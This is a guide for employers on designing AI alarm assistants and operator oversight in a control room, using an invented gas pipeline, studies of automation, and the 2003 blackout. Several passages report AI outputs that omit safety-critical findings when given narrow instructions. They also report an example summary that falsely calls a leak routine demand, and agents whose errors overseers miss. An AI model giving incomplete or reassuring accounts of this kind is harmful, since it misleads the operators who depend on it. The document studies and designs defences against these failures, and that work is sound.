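A machine can take over four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, recommending an action and carrying the action out. Researchers call the amount of work it does within each stage the level. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a 2021 talk for NASA by the psychologist Christopher Wickens, gives the example of an aid that helps pilots avoid collisions. At a low level it displays all the nearby aircraft, and at a higher level only the one most likely to be a threat. An aid that also helps with the decision might offer a choice ("climb or turn left") or, at a higher level, tell the pilot to climb. The degree of automation rises when the machine takes on a later stage, works at a higher level, or both.

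The functions of an alarm assistant fit on this scale as follows. The invented pipeline's assistant performs only the first three.

| Function | Stage | At a low level | At a high level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm filtering | Gathering | Moves minor alarms down the list | Removes them from the screen |
| Summaries | Gathering and analysing | Lists every reading outside its limits | Chooses what matters and describes it in a paragraph |
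| Diagnosis | Analysing | Offers several causes with the evidence for each | Names one cause |
| Advice | Recommending | Suggests several responses | Suggests one |
| Automatic action | Acting | Closes a valve when the operator approves | Closes the valve and then informs the operator |

The scale cannot rank every pair of systems. Suppose one assistant hides 95% of alarms but never suggests an action, while another shows every alarm and offers a few suggestions about valves. The first has a high level of automation at an early stage, the second has a low level at a late stage, and the definition does not determine which is more automated. This gap matters for control rooms because many employers would consider aggressive filtering without advice the cautious option.

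A diagnosis can also act as a recommendation. If the assistant reports that pressure is falling because demand has risen, it is in effect advising the operator to do nothing. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that AI decision aids often automate a person's analysis when the designers meant only to support it, and that the person risks becoming a passive supervisor. An employer should therefore classify an assistant by what operators stop doing once they have it, whatever the developer calls it.

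### What the experiments found

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision, and varied how much control the people kept. Then the expert system failed. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure, and the amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. The researchers thought the most likely cause of the loss was that people had gone from working things out to receiving answers.

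That was one experiment with one task. In 2014 Wickens, Linda Onnasch and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and by results, then measured how closely the two rankings matched. They used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (exactly opposite rankings) to +1 (identical rankings).

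More automation was correlated with better routine performance (average tau of 0.51 across 16 experiments). It was also correlated with worse performance after the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34, nine experiments), and with lower situation awareness (−0.29, eleven experiments). Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls.

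The result for awareness is the least certain of the three. Five of the eleven experiments found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. The team also counted some operator errors, such as failing to act when the automation gave no warning, as signs of lost awareness, so using lost awareness to explain the errors is partly circular. In the NASA talk, Wickens described the effect on awareness as weak but statistically significant, and noted that a correlation does not establish that lost awareness caused the poor recoveries. A newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. This makes a causal link more plausible, but it is still a correlation.

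The trade-off between routine work and performance after a breakdown was sharpest when automation went from analysing a situation to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, tau rose to 0.68 for routine work and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure is based on at most four experiments, because at least two of the six did not measure performance after a breakdown.

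An experiment with a simulated robotic arm, which Wickens described in the same talk, illustrates the difference. Participants steered the arm by hand, steered it with the help of an orange line on the screen showing the correct path, or used an autopilot that followed the line. After hours of practice and six trials with correct guidance, they did a seventh in which wrong coordinates sent the path into a table and the warning of nearby hazards also failed. The autopilot had given the best results in the routine trials but led to the worst in the seventh. The line had helped in the routine trials and did little harm when it was wrong, presumably because people who steer for themselves are still looking at the arm.

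The National Academies committee similarly concluded from this research that AI that helps people understand a situation is the least likely to leave them out of the loop, and AI that performs a whole function, from collecting data to acting on it, is the most likely. The committee also found that intermediate degrees of automation were better for awareness than full automation but generally not enough to overcome the problem.

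### The dispute over realistic control rooms

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students, often working on tasks they had learned that day. Jamieson and Skraaning, who run simulator studies for the nuclear industry, objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the experiments used anyone else. One tested pilots, one tested air traffic controllers, and two tested military personnel, with at least one of those two using tasks outside the participants' own work. None of the four found a loss of awareness or of performance after a breakdown. Three measured awareness and found no effect, and the experiment with controllers found no effect on anything it measured.

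Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the idea on licensed nuclear crews in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. The crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator, helped by a computerised system at four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was none. During a routine test of the pressure relief valves, one valve stuck open. The crews were supposed to close a second valve to block the leak, both then and when later disturbances involved the stuck valve again. The crews' awareness rose with the degree of automation, and neither their workload nor their handling of the failure changed measurably.

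Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections:

- The valve failed, but the assistance did not. A system that helps people manage faults, and keeps working, could easily make them better at it.
- The measure of awareness asked crews, after the scenario, how important various readings had been. A person can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
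- The crews themselves reported more trouble with being out of the loop at higher degrees of automation, and the researchers gave those reports little weight.
- With only eight crews, the study might have missed a real difference.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not reveal a trade-off between routine work and failures.

The fourth objection is somewhat weaker now that the nuclear researchers have added data from two more scenarios. The added data gave them a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for, and they still found no effect on response time or task performance. They could answer the third objection by pointing out that people judge their own awareness poorly. They also defended their awareness measure by arguing that nobody has properly validated any such measure for process control.

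The first objection is the most important for an employer, because a safety case that counts the operator as a backup for the assistant depends on what happens when the assistant fails. The objection does not really discredit the study. In the invented control room, a leak may develop while the assistant is working properly, or the assistant may itself hide the leak. The nuclear study applies to the first case, and gives fairly good evidence that more automation need not make professional crews worse. The 2014 meta-analysis applies to the second, but its evidence comes mainly from students and simple tasks.

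Wickens described a study in Singapore in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. Their performance dropped the first time the aid failed, when one of its recommendations sent an aircraft towards another. The researchers did not test what happens when a less automated aid fails, so the result shows that experienced people perform worse when automation fails, but not that the drop grows with the degree of automation.

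Nuclear crews also differ from the operator in the invented control room, who works alone with nobody to notice what they miss. The question remains open for complex workplaces, as Wickens and colleagues concluded. Practitioners have also had mixed experiences with the scale. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, several airlines wrote policies around fixed levels of automation and later replaced them, because pilots combine the functions of an autoflight system in ways that cannot be ranked from less to more automated. Employers do better to decide function by function than to choose one level for the whole control room.

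### Alarm filters and newer assistants

An experiment published in 2025, with 192 participants in simulated air traffic control, is evidence against the view that filtering is safe because it belongs to an early stage. Some participants had an aid that highlighted aircraft on course for a conflict and left them to resolve it. Others had an aid that resolved the conflicts itself. Each aid failed once. The share of participants who missed the failure was 42 percentage points higher with the highlighting aid, the opposite of what we would expect from the lumberjack effect.

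Participants were probably using the highlighting to decide where to look, so aircraft without a highlight got little attention. When the more automated aid failed but the highlighting kept working, participants with both aids noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than those with only the more automated aid. A reliable early stage therefore helps people catch errors at a later one, but if the early stage is unreliable, it can undermine everything after it. In the invented control room, the alarm filter is the early stage.

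Few studies have yet tested such failures with the newest assistants. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) put 92 people, mostly chemical-engineering students, in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Of four groups of 23, the first had no support, the second had alarm filtering, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both plus an AI decision-support system. Each participant faced three plant faults, such as a nitrogen valve that stopped working, and one fault set off a flood of alarms. The AI did not fail, so the experiment can show which kind of support helps people through a plant fault. This makes it closer to the nuclear study than to the experiments on failing automation.

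*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models that omit otherwise reportable* (2026) examines AI models that, when given a specific task, leave out safety-critical signals they would otherwise report. It argues that these omissions and operators' own lapses of attention compound each other. An assistant asked to summarise compressor performance, for example, might not mention a pressure reading that it would have reported if asked for anything unusual. An operator who reads a clear, competent summary has little reason to look for what it left out.

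### Counting the missed events

None of these studies gives an employer the figure it needs most, the share of an assistant's misses that the employer's own operators would catch. The following example, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how much depends on that figure.

Suppose the pipeline has 400 significant events a year, counting everything the operator ought to notice, such as a compressor trip or a valve that does not respond. The serious faults are far rarer, arising about once every three weeks. An operator working without the assistant misses 7% of the events, or 28 a year. The assistant misses 2%, or 8, though the operator may still catch some of those from other evidence.

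| Arrangement | Missed by the assistant | Caught by the operator | Missed by both, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | – | – | 28 |
| Assistant and aware operator | 8 | 90% | 0.8 |
| Assistant and out-of-the-loop operator | 8 | 30% | 5.6 |
| Better assistant and largely disengaged operator | 0.8 | 10% | 0.72 |

With the same assistant, an aware operator leaves one-seventh as many missed events as an operator who is out of the loop. An employer that installed the assistant and let awareness slip would still have cut missed events from 28 to 5.6 and might be satisfied with that, although keeping operators aware would have cut them to 0.8.

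The bottom row shows that operator awareness alone does not determine how much monitoring to hand to the AI. An assistant that misses only 0.2% of events, paired with an operator who catches almost nothing, does slightly better than the ordinary assistant with an alert operator. The better assistant does better even though the example reflects the automation conundrum, in which more reliable automation leaves people less ready to take over. If the employer could also keep its operators aware with the better assistant, only 0.08 events a year would get through, but the conundrum is a reason to doubt that it could.

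These comparisons depend heavily on two assumptions. One is that the operator is equally likely to catch an event whatever the reason the assistant missed it. Estimating that likelihood from the operator's record without the assistant would also wrongly assume that the two miss events independently. They often read the same instruments, and a slow leak hidden in noisy readings is hard for both to detect. An operator who misses 7% of all events when working alone therefore cannot be assumed to miss only 7% of the 8 events the assistant missed, or 0.56.

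Suppose 3 of the 8 misses happen because a pressure sensor has frozen at a normal value, and the operator's screen shows the same frozen value. Even an aware operator catches none of those 3 and 90% of the other 5, so 3.5 events get through instead of 0.8. With an out-of-the-loop operator, 6.5 get through. Awareness now reduces the number that get through by less than half, rather than by a factor of seven. Spending money on a second sensor might achieve more than spending it on keeping the operator alert.

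With the better assistant, the number of missed events depends much less on the operator. Even if the operator caught nothing, only 0.8 events a year would get through. But the 0.2% miss rate is hard to verify. By a common rule of thumb, if an assistant has missed nothing in a given number of events, its highest plausible miss rate, at 95% confidence, is three divided by that number. Showing that the rate is no more than 0.2% would therefore take 1,500 events without a miss, or nearly four years of operation on this pipeline. The employer can get there faster by replaying old events, provided that the developer did not train the assistant on them. Software alone won't fix a frozen sensor, so an assistant this good would also need better instruments.

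The calculation also treats every missed event as equally bad. An unnoticed compressor trip may cost some fuel, while an unnoticed rupture may kill people. An assistant trained on past events has had many compressor trips to learn from and very few ruptures, so its remaining misses may be disproportionately serious. Suppose that one in twenty of the events that the ordinary assistant and the aware operator together miss is severe, compared with one in five for the better assistant and the disengaged operator. Then the first pair misses a severe event about once in 25 years and the second about once in seven, although the second pair misses fewer events overall.

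An employer should therefore do this calculation separately for each kind of serious event. The numbers will be small and uncertain, and there may be no local record of ruptures. Engineers can use failure rates from other pipelines, and they can estimate from simulator exercises how often operators catch what the assistant missed. A late catch should count as a miss, because an operator who identifies a rupture after half an hour has prevented little of the damage.

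### Keeping some channels manual

If severe events matter most, the simplest precaution is to send the few signals that reveal them straight to the operator, without the assistant filtering or ranking them. In the invented control room, these could be the alarms for a rapid fall in pressure, which are few enough for one person to read them all. The assistant can filter the repeated alarms from a flickering switch or a station under maintenance, which make up most of the volume and carry little information.

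This arrangement also supports the claim that the operator is a separate safeguard, because the operator no longer learns of a rupture only through the assistant. The manual channel should use separate sensors too, if possible. It produces false alarms, and an operator who gets too many may start to ignore it. The employer also has to avoid adding alarms to the channel after each incident, or it could end up containing the whole alarm list again.

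Hazards that develop within seconds need an automatic response in any case, so the employer can automate every stage.

### Rotating the work

Another option is to hand monitoring back to the operator part of the time. Research that the National Academies committee reviewed found that periods of manual work reduced workload and kept people more engaged during those periods. They also help preserve skills, though practice for that purpose needs its own schedule.

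Rotation may improve awareness only modestly. Suppose the operator reads every alarm from one-third of the network, switching to a different third each hour, while the assistant filters the rest and runs in the background as a check. If the operator catches 90% of the assistant's misses in the third they are reading and 30% elsewhere, the average is 50%, and the number of events that both miss falls from 5.6 a year to 4. Keeping particular channels manual all the time would catch more of the events those channels reveal. In one study that the committee cites, the degree of automation mainly affected awareness, while the time spent under automation mainly affected workload, which is another reason not to expect too much of rotation.

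Somebody also has to decide when to change how much monitoring the AI does. If the operator decides, they can prepare for the change, but they may be too busy to make it when it would help most. If the software decides, it can react to a drop in the operator's performance or a rise in workload, but the change may surprise them. Studies comparing the two have generally favoured letting the operator decide, though the committee notes that there are few such studies. In a control room, a fixed timetable that the operator can suspend during an incident avoids most of these problems.

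### Handing over in stages

An employer can check an AI assistant closely at first and loosen the checks as evidence of its reliability builds up. In a hypothetical example, an AI system prescribes acne creams. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it is issued. For the next 400, the physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and after that checks only a weekly sample.

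The same rule of thumb applies to the thresholds. If the physician found no errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 patients without an error it could be as high as 0.6%. That may be good enough evidence for acne creams, but it would be poor evidence for an alarm filter that may hide a leak.

The invented pipeline could begin with the assistant running unseen while the operator handles every alarm and engineers compare the assistant's record with the operator's. Next, the assistant would rank alarms but hide none. It would then hide one type of minor alarm, and later others, one type at a time. At each step the employer would need evidence about both the assistant's misses and the operator's ability to catch them, because the two change in different ways.

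The comparison period gives a fair measure of the assistant's miss rate, but not of how well operators will catch those misses later, because they are still doing all the monitoring themselves and are as aware as they will ever be. The employer has to measure how well they catch misses again some months into each stage, once they are used to the assistant, because a test in the first week will find them more alert than they will be later.

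Weekly samples can also miss rare mistakes. If the assistant hides 5,000 alarms a week and an engineer checks 50 of them at random, a single wrongly hidden alarm has a 1% chance of being in the sample. Sampling is good for finding mistakes the assistant makes often. To find rare ones, the engineer has to start with repair records, leak surveys and calls from the public, and check what the assistant displayed at the time.

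The stages should also be reversible. If the assistant misses a serious event, operators fail the wrong-explanation exercise, or the developer changes the model, the employer should be able to return to the last stage it has evidence for. This requires enough people on shift to read the alarms, so an employer that cuts staff as soon as the assistant starts filtering alarms cannot go back, even if its plan allows it.

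## Designing alerts, summaries and displays that keep the operator informed

The operator learns about the network mainly from a few screens, however much of the monitoring the employer hands over to the AI assistant. To meet the leak requirement, an operator who was busy with something else must be able to work out what is happening from those screens within five minutes.

No screen can show everything in the task analysis at once. The designer has to choose what stays visible when the operator glances up from another job, and what can sit one click away. For the invented pipeline's assistant, the choice might look like this:

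| What the operator must see | Always on the screen | One click away |
|---|---|---|
| State of the network | Pressure in each segment against its normal range, with the direction of change | The past day's readings, drawn as lines |
| What the assistant has filtered out | Number of alarms hidden in the past hour, by segment | The hidden alarms, in order of arrival |
| Its confidence | "Measured", "forecast" or "unknown" beside each explanation | How often explanations of this kind have been right |
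| Its data sources | Stations with late or missing readings, marked on the map | The readings behind each explanation, and their age |
| Whether it is working | The time of the last successful test alarm | A log of past outages |

Filtering hides alarms that would help the operator sense that one stretch of pipe is unsettled. A count of the hidden alarms takes up little space and restores some of that awareness.

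Confidence is harder to show honestly. A percentage printed by the assistant helps only if explanations marked 80% turn out to be right about eight times in ten. Checking that to within six percentage points takes about 170 cases with a known outcome. The invented pipeline has a serious fault about once every three weeks, so the company running it would need nearly ten years of serious faults to check the percentages that matter most. A label such as "forecast" needs no such record, and it prompts the operator to look for a measurement.

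The always-visible column belongs on a large shared screen. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* calls these "comfort displays", which show everyone in the room the highest-level information. The control room at the centre of the 2003 blackout, North America's largest, had no map of its grid on the wall.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

On the afternoon of August 14, 2003, the alarms failed at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, and for almost an hour and a half its operators took the lack of alerts to mean that the grid was operating normally. According to *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003), the interim report of the US-Canadian task force that investigated, the blackout that day affected an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, cut off 61,800 megawatts of demand, and left some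 parts of the United States without power for two days.

Demand was high that day but not a record. At 13:31 a large generating unit at Eastlake, in northern Ohio, shut down, and FirstEnergy had to import more power. The company did not run a contingency analysis, which calculates whether the grid could withstand losing one more line or plant. The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14.

| Time | Grid and computers | Control room |
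|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls | The screens go quiet |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | No alarm. The neighbouring company AEP calls at 14:32, and FirstEnergy's operators see nothing at their end |
| 14:41 | The main server fails, and the stalled alarm program moves to the backup | The computer staff get an automatic page, but the operators do not |
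| 14:54 | The backup server fails | Screens that normally refresh every 1 to 3 seconds take up to 59 |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line hits a tree while carrying 44% of its rated load, and disconnects | No alarm |
| 15:08 | The computer staff restart the main server, and diagnostics show every program running. The alarms are still frozen | Nobody asks the operators whether alarms are arriving |
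| 15:19 | | AEP calls again about the 14:27 event. The operator answers that there were no alarms, so there is no problem |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line hits a tree and disconnects | No alarm |
| 15:42 | Star–South Canton has just disconnected for good | An operator tells the computer staff that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers" |
| 15:45 | Smaller lines are failing one after another | The shift supervisor warns a manager that they seem to be losing the system |
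| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line disconnects, and the blackout spreads across the north-east | |

Only the alarms and some of the displays had failed. The rest of the system went on collecting mostly correct readings and sending them to neighbouring companies. FirstEnergy's operators could have found the lost lines by paging through individual screens, but they had no reason to try. When AEP, a nuclear plant and others phoned with signs of trouble, the operators compared each report with their own screens, which showed no problem, and concluded that the trouble was elsewhere. The paper charts were misleading too, because the paper kept scrolling while the pens drew a flat line at the last valid value. Investigators found no sign that anyone noticed the flat lines.

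The Midwest ISO (MISO), which oversaw reliability across the region, also lost a monitoring tool without noticing. Every five minutes its software estimated the state of the grid, and engineers used the result to check whether the grid could survive the next fault. At about 12:15 the estimate went wrong because the model treated an out-of-service line as working. An analyst switched off the five-minute timer to fix the problem and had a correct result by 13:07, but went to lunch without switching the timer back on. MISO discovered this at about 14:40, but a second unrecorded outage then blocked the software. It was not fully working again until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

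A warning at 14:15 would have given FirstEnergy's operators 111 minutes before the cascade, instead of the 24 they had after one of them reported the computer problem. The investigators' modelling suggests that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed could have averted the blackout. The operators might not have made that cut even with working alarms, because FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for shedding demand and they had never practised such an emergency on a simulator. Alarms also would not have fixed the problem of untrimmed trees, which brought down three major lines. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the industry's reliability body, NERC, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and traces the blackout to decisions and omissions by people and organisations, including the decision to run a control room on an alarm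 system that could stop without any sign.

### An alarm for the assistant's own failure

FirstEnergy could have configured its system to raise an alarm when its alarms stopped working, but it had not done so. Operators must likewise get an alarm when an AI assistant fails.

A stalled program can't report that it has stalled, so a separate program, preferably on a separate machine, has to monitor it. That monitor has to check more than whether the assistant is running, since FirstEnergy's diagnostics showed every program running at 15:08 while the alarms stayed frozen. A better check sends a test alarm through the whole chain and confirms that it reaches the operator's screen. The warning has to go to the operator as well as the computer staff, and appear even when someone has switched the assistant off on purpose, as MISO's analyst did with the timer.

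An alert that the assistant has failed should make a sound as well as appear on the display. The National Academies committee noted that people are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and outside the centre of their vision, and the failure of a reliable assistant can be all of these.

Suppose the invented control room's monitor sends a test alarm every minute, and one in 10,000 is lost for harmless reasons. A warning after every missing test would give a false warning about once a week. If the monitor waits for two missing tests in a row, the false warnings almost disappear, and the operator still learns of a real failure within about three minutes. A network fault long enough to block two tests would also trigger the warning, but the operator would want to know about that anyway. When the warning sounds, the filter should open automatically so that every alarm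 reaches the screen again, with those from the past hour grouped by segment so that they don't overwhelm the operator.

Test alarms do not detect wrong judgments by an assistant that is working as built. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a language-model system that handles alerts for a large company's cloud computers. If the model judges that an alert needs no action, the system stays silent. This spares the engineers many needless alerts, but an engineer who sees nothing can't tell whether there was no problem, the model judged wrongly, or the program stalled. A line such as "41 alerts judged harmless in the past hour, the last at 05:28" would show whether the program was running and let the engineer review the 41 alerts.

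### Showing how the tool works, or what it is doing and why

Designers usually call the remedy transparency. In nuclear research, Skraaning and Jamieson separated "seeing-into" transparency, which explains the automation's inner workings, from "seeing-through" transparency, which explains its function and use. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, argues that the first kind probably can't be achieved for AI in a nuclear control room, because nobody can formally explain how such models work internally. Bye considers the second kind achievable, for instance by giving the reasons behind a conclusion.

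A pipeline operator needs to know whether gas is escaping. A chart of which inputs most influenced the AI assistant's model would not show that, though engineers could use it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, where someone corrects individual outputs as they appear, from systemic oversight, where specialists look for patterns over days or weeks and redesign or retrain the system. Information about the model's internal workings belongs with the specialists, and keeping it off the operator's console leaves more room for pressure readings.

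The best-known guide to the second kind is the situation awareness-based transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It applies Endsley's three levels to what a software agent should show its user. At the first level the agent shows what it is doing and its goals, at the second its reasons, and at the third what it expects to happen next and how uncertain that is.

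For the pipeline assistant, the first level might be "hiding repeated alarms from station 7" and the second "the same communication fault has recurred four times". The third might be "pressure should level off near 58 bar by 07:00, when morning demand peaks". Designers are most tempted to leave out the third level, but it may be the most useful because it lets the operator catch a wrong explanation. If the pressure is still falling at 07:00, demand was not the whole cause.

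Experiments have mostly supported showing operators an agent's reasoning, within limits. In 2016 Mercado, Chen and colleagues had people direct groups of uncrewed vehicles with the help of an agent that recommended plans and was wrong in three missions out of eight. People made better choices as the agent showed more of its reasoning and projections, and neither their workload nor their response times rose measurably. Wright, Chen and colleagues found a limit the same year, in a task where an agent suggested route changes for a convoy and was right about two-thirds of the time. People who saw its reasons accepted fewer bad suggestions than people who saw none, but performance fell again when people saw still more information.

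Explanations also take time to read. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists a manageable supervisory load among the conditions for effective oversight, along with situation awareness, predictability and time to intervene, so a display that adds to the operator's load can weaken some of the other conditions. The agents in the convoy and vehicle experiments were wrong about a third of the time, which gave people a strong reason to read explanations. People have much less reason to read them when an assistant misses one event in fifty. According to the National Academies committee, greater transparency helps only once a person's attention is on the AI system.

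Newer studies of AI agents suggest that more visible reasoning can raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which people checked a computer-using agent's work from a record of its steps. With the usual record, which mixes steps with summaries, people missed small errors that had large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident in their answers, but hardly improved their final accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people oversaw agents writing code. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while the share of defects they caught varied widely. Many ran tests and inspected the output without producing the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect.

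An operator could do the same with the pipeline assistant by reading its explanation, opening the pressure chart and seeing that the pressure has fallen. Both rising demand and a leak would lower the pressure, so the display has to show the reading that would distinguish the two.

### What language models leave out

A language model writing a summary can also leave out a hazard that it is able to describe. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested this in June 2026 with 64 constructed radiology cases. Each case described a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Each of four models received every case three times, with a different instruction each time.

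When asked to report everything significant, the models mentioned the second finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, two OpenAI models mentioned the second finding in 8% and 9% of cases, and two Anthropic models did so in 48% and 53%. When told to report only the nodule, no model ever mentioned the second finding. The models did the task they were given, completing the nodule work-up in 91% of cases.

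Following an instruction doesn't excuse an omission by a model or a person, though it may seem unfair to fault a model for obeying. Shin points out that the people who missed the gorilla in the famous psychology experiment were also following an instruction, to count basketball passes. If the instruction causes the omission, the developer can change the instruction.

Length also matters. In a further test on 24 of the cases, asking a single narrow question about the nodule cut the rate at which models mentioned the second finding from 100% to near zero. Those answers averaged 189 characters, against 1,770 for the open instruction. When the models answered two or three questions at greater length, one Anthropic model mentioned the finding 88% of the time, while the OpenAI models stayed at zero. A half-hourly summary is also a short answer to a narrow question, and many employers would ask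 the developer to make it shorter.

Buying a stronger model doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Under both narrower instructions, GPT-5 left out the second finding in every usable answer (21 of 24 cases under the strict instruction, but only 9 under the ordinary request for a work-up). Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96%, even when the instruction forbade it. An employer therefore has to test the exact model it is buying. The size of the effect in a control room is unknown. Shin's cases were short constructed texts, and other language models judged the answers. The models left out less in a parallel set of driving scenarios, where the hazards were easier to notice, but a missing flow reading is very hard to notice.

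Shin also tested a remedy in which a second model received the original case and the first model's narrow report, then looked for anything critical the report had omitted. It recovered every missing finding in 24 cases. In 24 matched cases with no second finding, it raised three false alerts (about 12%), none of which falsely reported an emergency.

At that rate, a second model checking 48 summaries a day for the invented pipeline would raise about six false alerts a day. A serious fault arises in about one half-hour in a thousand, so there would be roughly 125 false alerts for each real fault, and operators would soon stop reading them. The second model's findings should therefore go into the summary as an added line, where a false one wastes a few seconds. The second model can recover only what was in the data. If a station has stopped sending readings, neither model can detect what is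 happening there, and ordinary software has to flag the gap.

### The attention a chat window takes

Many developers now put a chat window beside the process display so that operators can ask questions in plain language. *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (Oveisi and Manjunatha, 2026) measured where people look when they have such a window. Thirteen people at Oklahoma State University played a rescue game on a grid of rooms, with fires, locked doors and victims whose health declined with every move. Each played three 15-minute rounds while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. In two of the rounds they could press a key to get directions from a language model, which also briefly revealed the victims' hidden health.

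People using the language model scored about 267 points more (saving a healthy victim earned 10) and rescued more victims per move, but they did not save measurably more victims in total. They spent less time looking at the game and more looking at the chat, though the increase in chat time was only about half the decrease in game time. Their pupil size also varied more, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of greater mental load or arousal.

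Participants the researchers classed as experts had a smaller drop in time spent looking at the game, about two-fifths of the drop among novices. Experts also moved their eyes more when the model was available, as if checking its advice against the scene. But "expert" meant only that they had done well on two tests of visual attention, and none of them was a trained rescuer. With 13 participants, the comparison between the groups is the least reliable part of the study.

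Some of the shift was bound to happen, because the game hid information that only the assistant could reveal. The assistant also gave no deliberately wrong advice, so the study did not measure what people missed when it misled them. The results are still enough to worry a control-room designer, because reading takes operators' eyes off the pipeline, and those with the weakest attention skills may look away the most.

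The assistant's text belongs where the operator should be looking. In the invented control room, the assistant can explain a pressure fall in a sentence or two beside the pressure line for that segment, and highlight the readings it used. The operator can type questions, but the answers should open next to the relevant trend and never cover it. While a high-priority alarm is active, the assistant should not start conversations.

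### One half-hourly summary, before and after

Suppose it is 05:30 in the invented control room and the assistant produces this:

> 05:00–05:30. Network stable. 14 alarms processed, none requiring action. Slight pressure decrease at station 7 due to morning demand. No faults detected.

Pressure at station 7 has been falling since 04:00, from 60 bar to 58.2. It drops by 0.6 bar, or 1%, every half-hour, and in each summary the assistant has called the loss slight and attributed it to demand. The leak requirement applies only when pressure falls by 5% in ten minutes, so it hasn't been triggered. At this rate the pressure will reach 54 bar, the lowest that customers downstream can use, at about 09:00, and the operator may learn of the problem only then.

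The assistant has had no measurement of demand since 04:12, when the flow meter at station 7 stopped sending data, and has used a forecast instead. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a concise summary can hide the point at which the decisive action occurred, which here was the switch to the forecast. The meter set off an alarm when it dropped out, but the assistant hid the alarm as a repeated communication fault.

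The redesigned summary, from the same data, reads:

For example, an alert for a gas pipeline operator could show that pressure at station 7 is falling and that the cause is not confirmed. It would list the readings (60.0 bar at 04:00, 59.4 at 04:30, 58.8 at 05:00 and 58.2 now) and show that, at this rate, pressure will reach 54 bar by about 09:00. It would give the possible causes as morning demand or a leak between stations 6 and 7, and note that the demand figure is a forecast and that there has been no flow reading from station 7 since 04:12. To help the operator decide, it would suggest phoning the customers at station 7 for their meter readings, and suspecting a leak if they are not taking more gas than usual. It would also list the 5 alarms hidden on this segment since 04:00 (4 communication faults and 1 falling-pressure warning). For the rest of the pipeline, it would show that all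 stations are reporting, that no pressure is more than 2% from normal, and that the last test alarm was received at 05:29.

Ordinary software should calculate the trend, the hidden-alarm count and the age of each reading and place them in the summary. The language model should then describe the possible causes. The model is much less likely to invent a pressure if it never writes the numbers. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on language models that analyse computer logs, found a similar division of work in the most effective summarisers, which sort the log entries and select the important ones before the model writes anything.

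The comparison also has to reach back further than the previous summary. In this example, any change of more than 2% within two hours triggers the long form, though the change in any single half-hour was too small to do so. The assistant may name one cause without offering an alternative only if a measurement supports it. The "to decide" line addresses the failure in the coding experiment, where people checked diligently but never made the check that mattered.

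The old summary deleted the communication faults, whereas the new one groups them. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which 99 people worked from explanations that kept irrelevant details, removed them, grouped them, or combined removal and grouping. The type of explanation had an effect on accuracy that was only just statistically significant, and a clearer effect on response time. It did not measurably change people's confidence, so they may not notice the difference a simplification makes. The researchers knew which details were irrelevant, but in the control room the assistant has to guess, and grouping details instead of deleting them gives the operator a chance to correct a wrong guess. The four communication faults, for example, looked irrelevant until the missing meter became the main concern.

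The new summary takes about half a minute to read, compared with six seconds for the old one. Even if all 24 summaries in a twelve-hour shift were that long, the operator would spend only about twelve minutes reading them, but they would probably be skimming by the tenth uneventful one. The long form should therefore appear only when something crosses a threshold. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of a tool for supervising several coding agents at once, found a similar tension. The tool helped people notice when an agent needed them and complete more work, but their accounts suggested that the overview made it harder to stay engaged with the details. The study treats the amount of detail a tool hides as a design decision that users should be able to see and designers should revisit as users gain experience.

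The pipeline's 2% threshold will soon need this kind of revision, because real demand will cross it almost every cold winter morning and the operator will get an unnecessarily long summary. Before applying the threshold, subtracting only the demand that a working meter has recorded is safer than subtracting the usual morning fall, which would hide a leak that began at breakfast time. The summary then stays short on most mornings and gets longer when the meter at station 7 fails.

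## Preventing misuse in daily work

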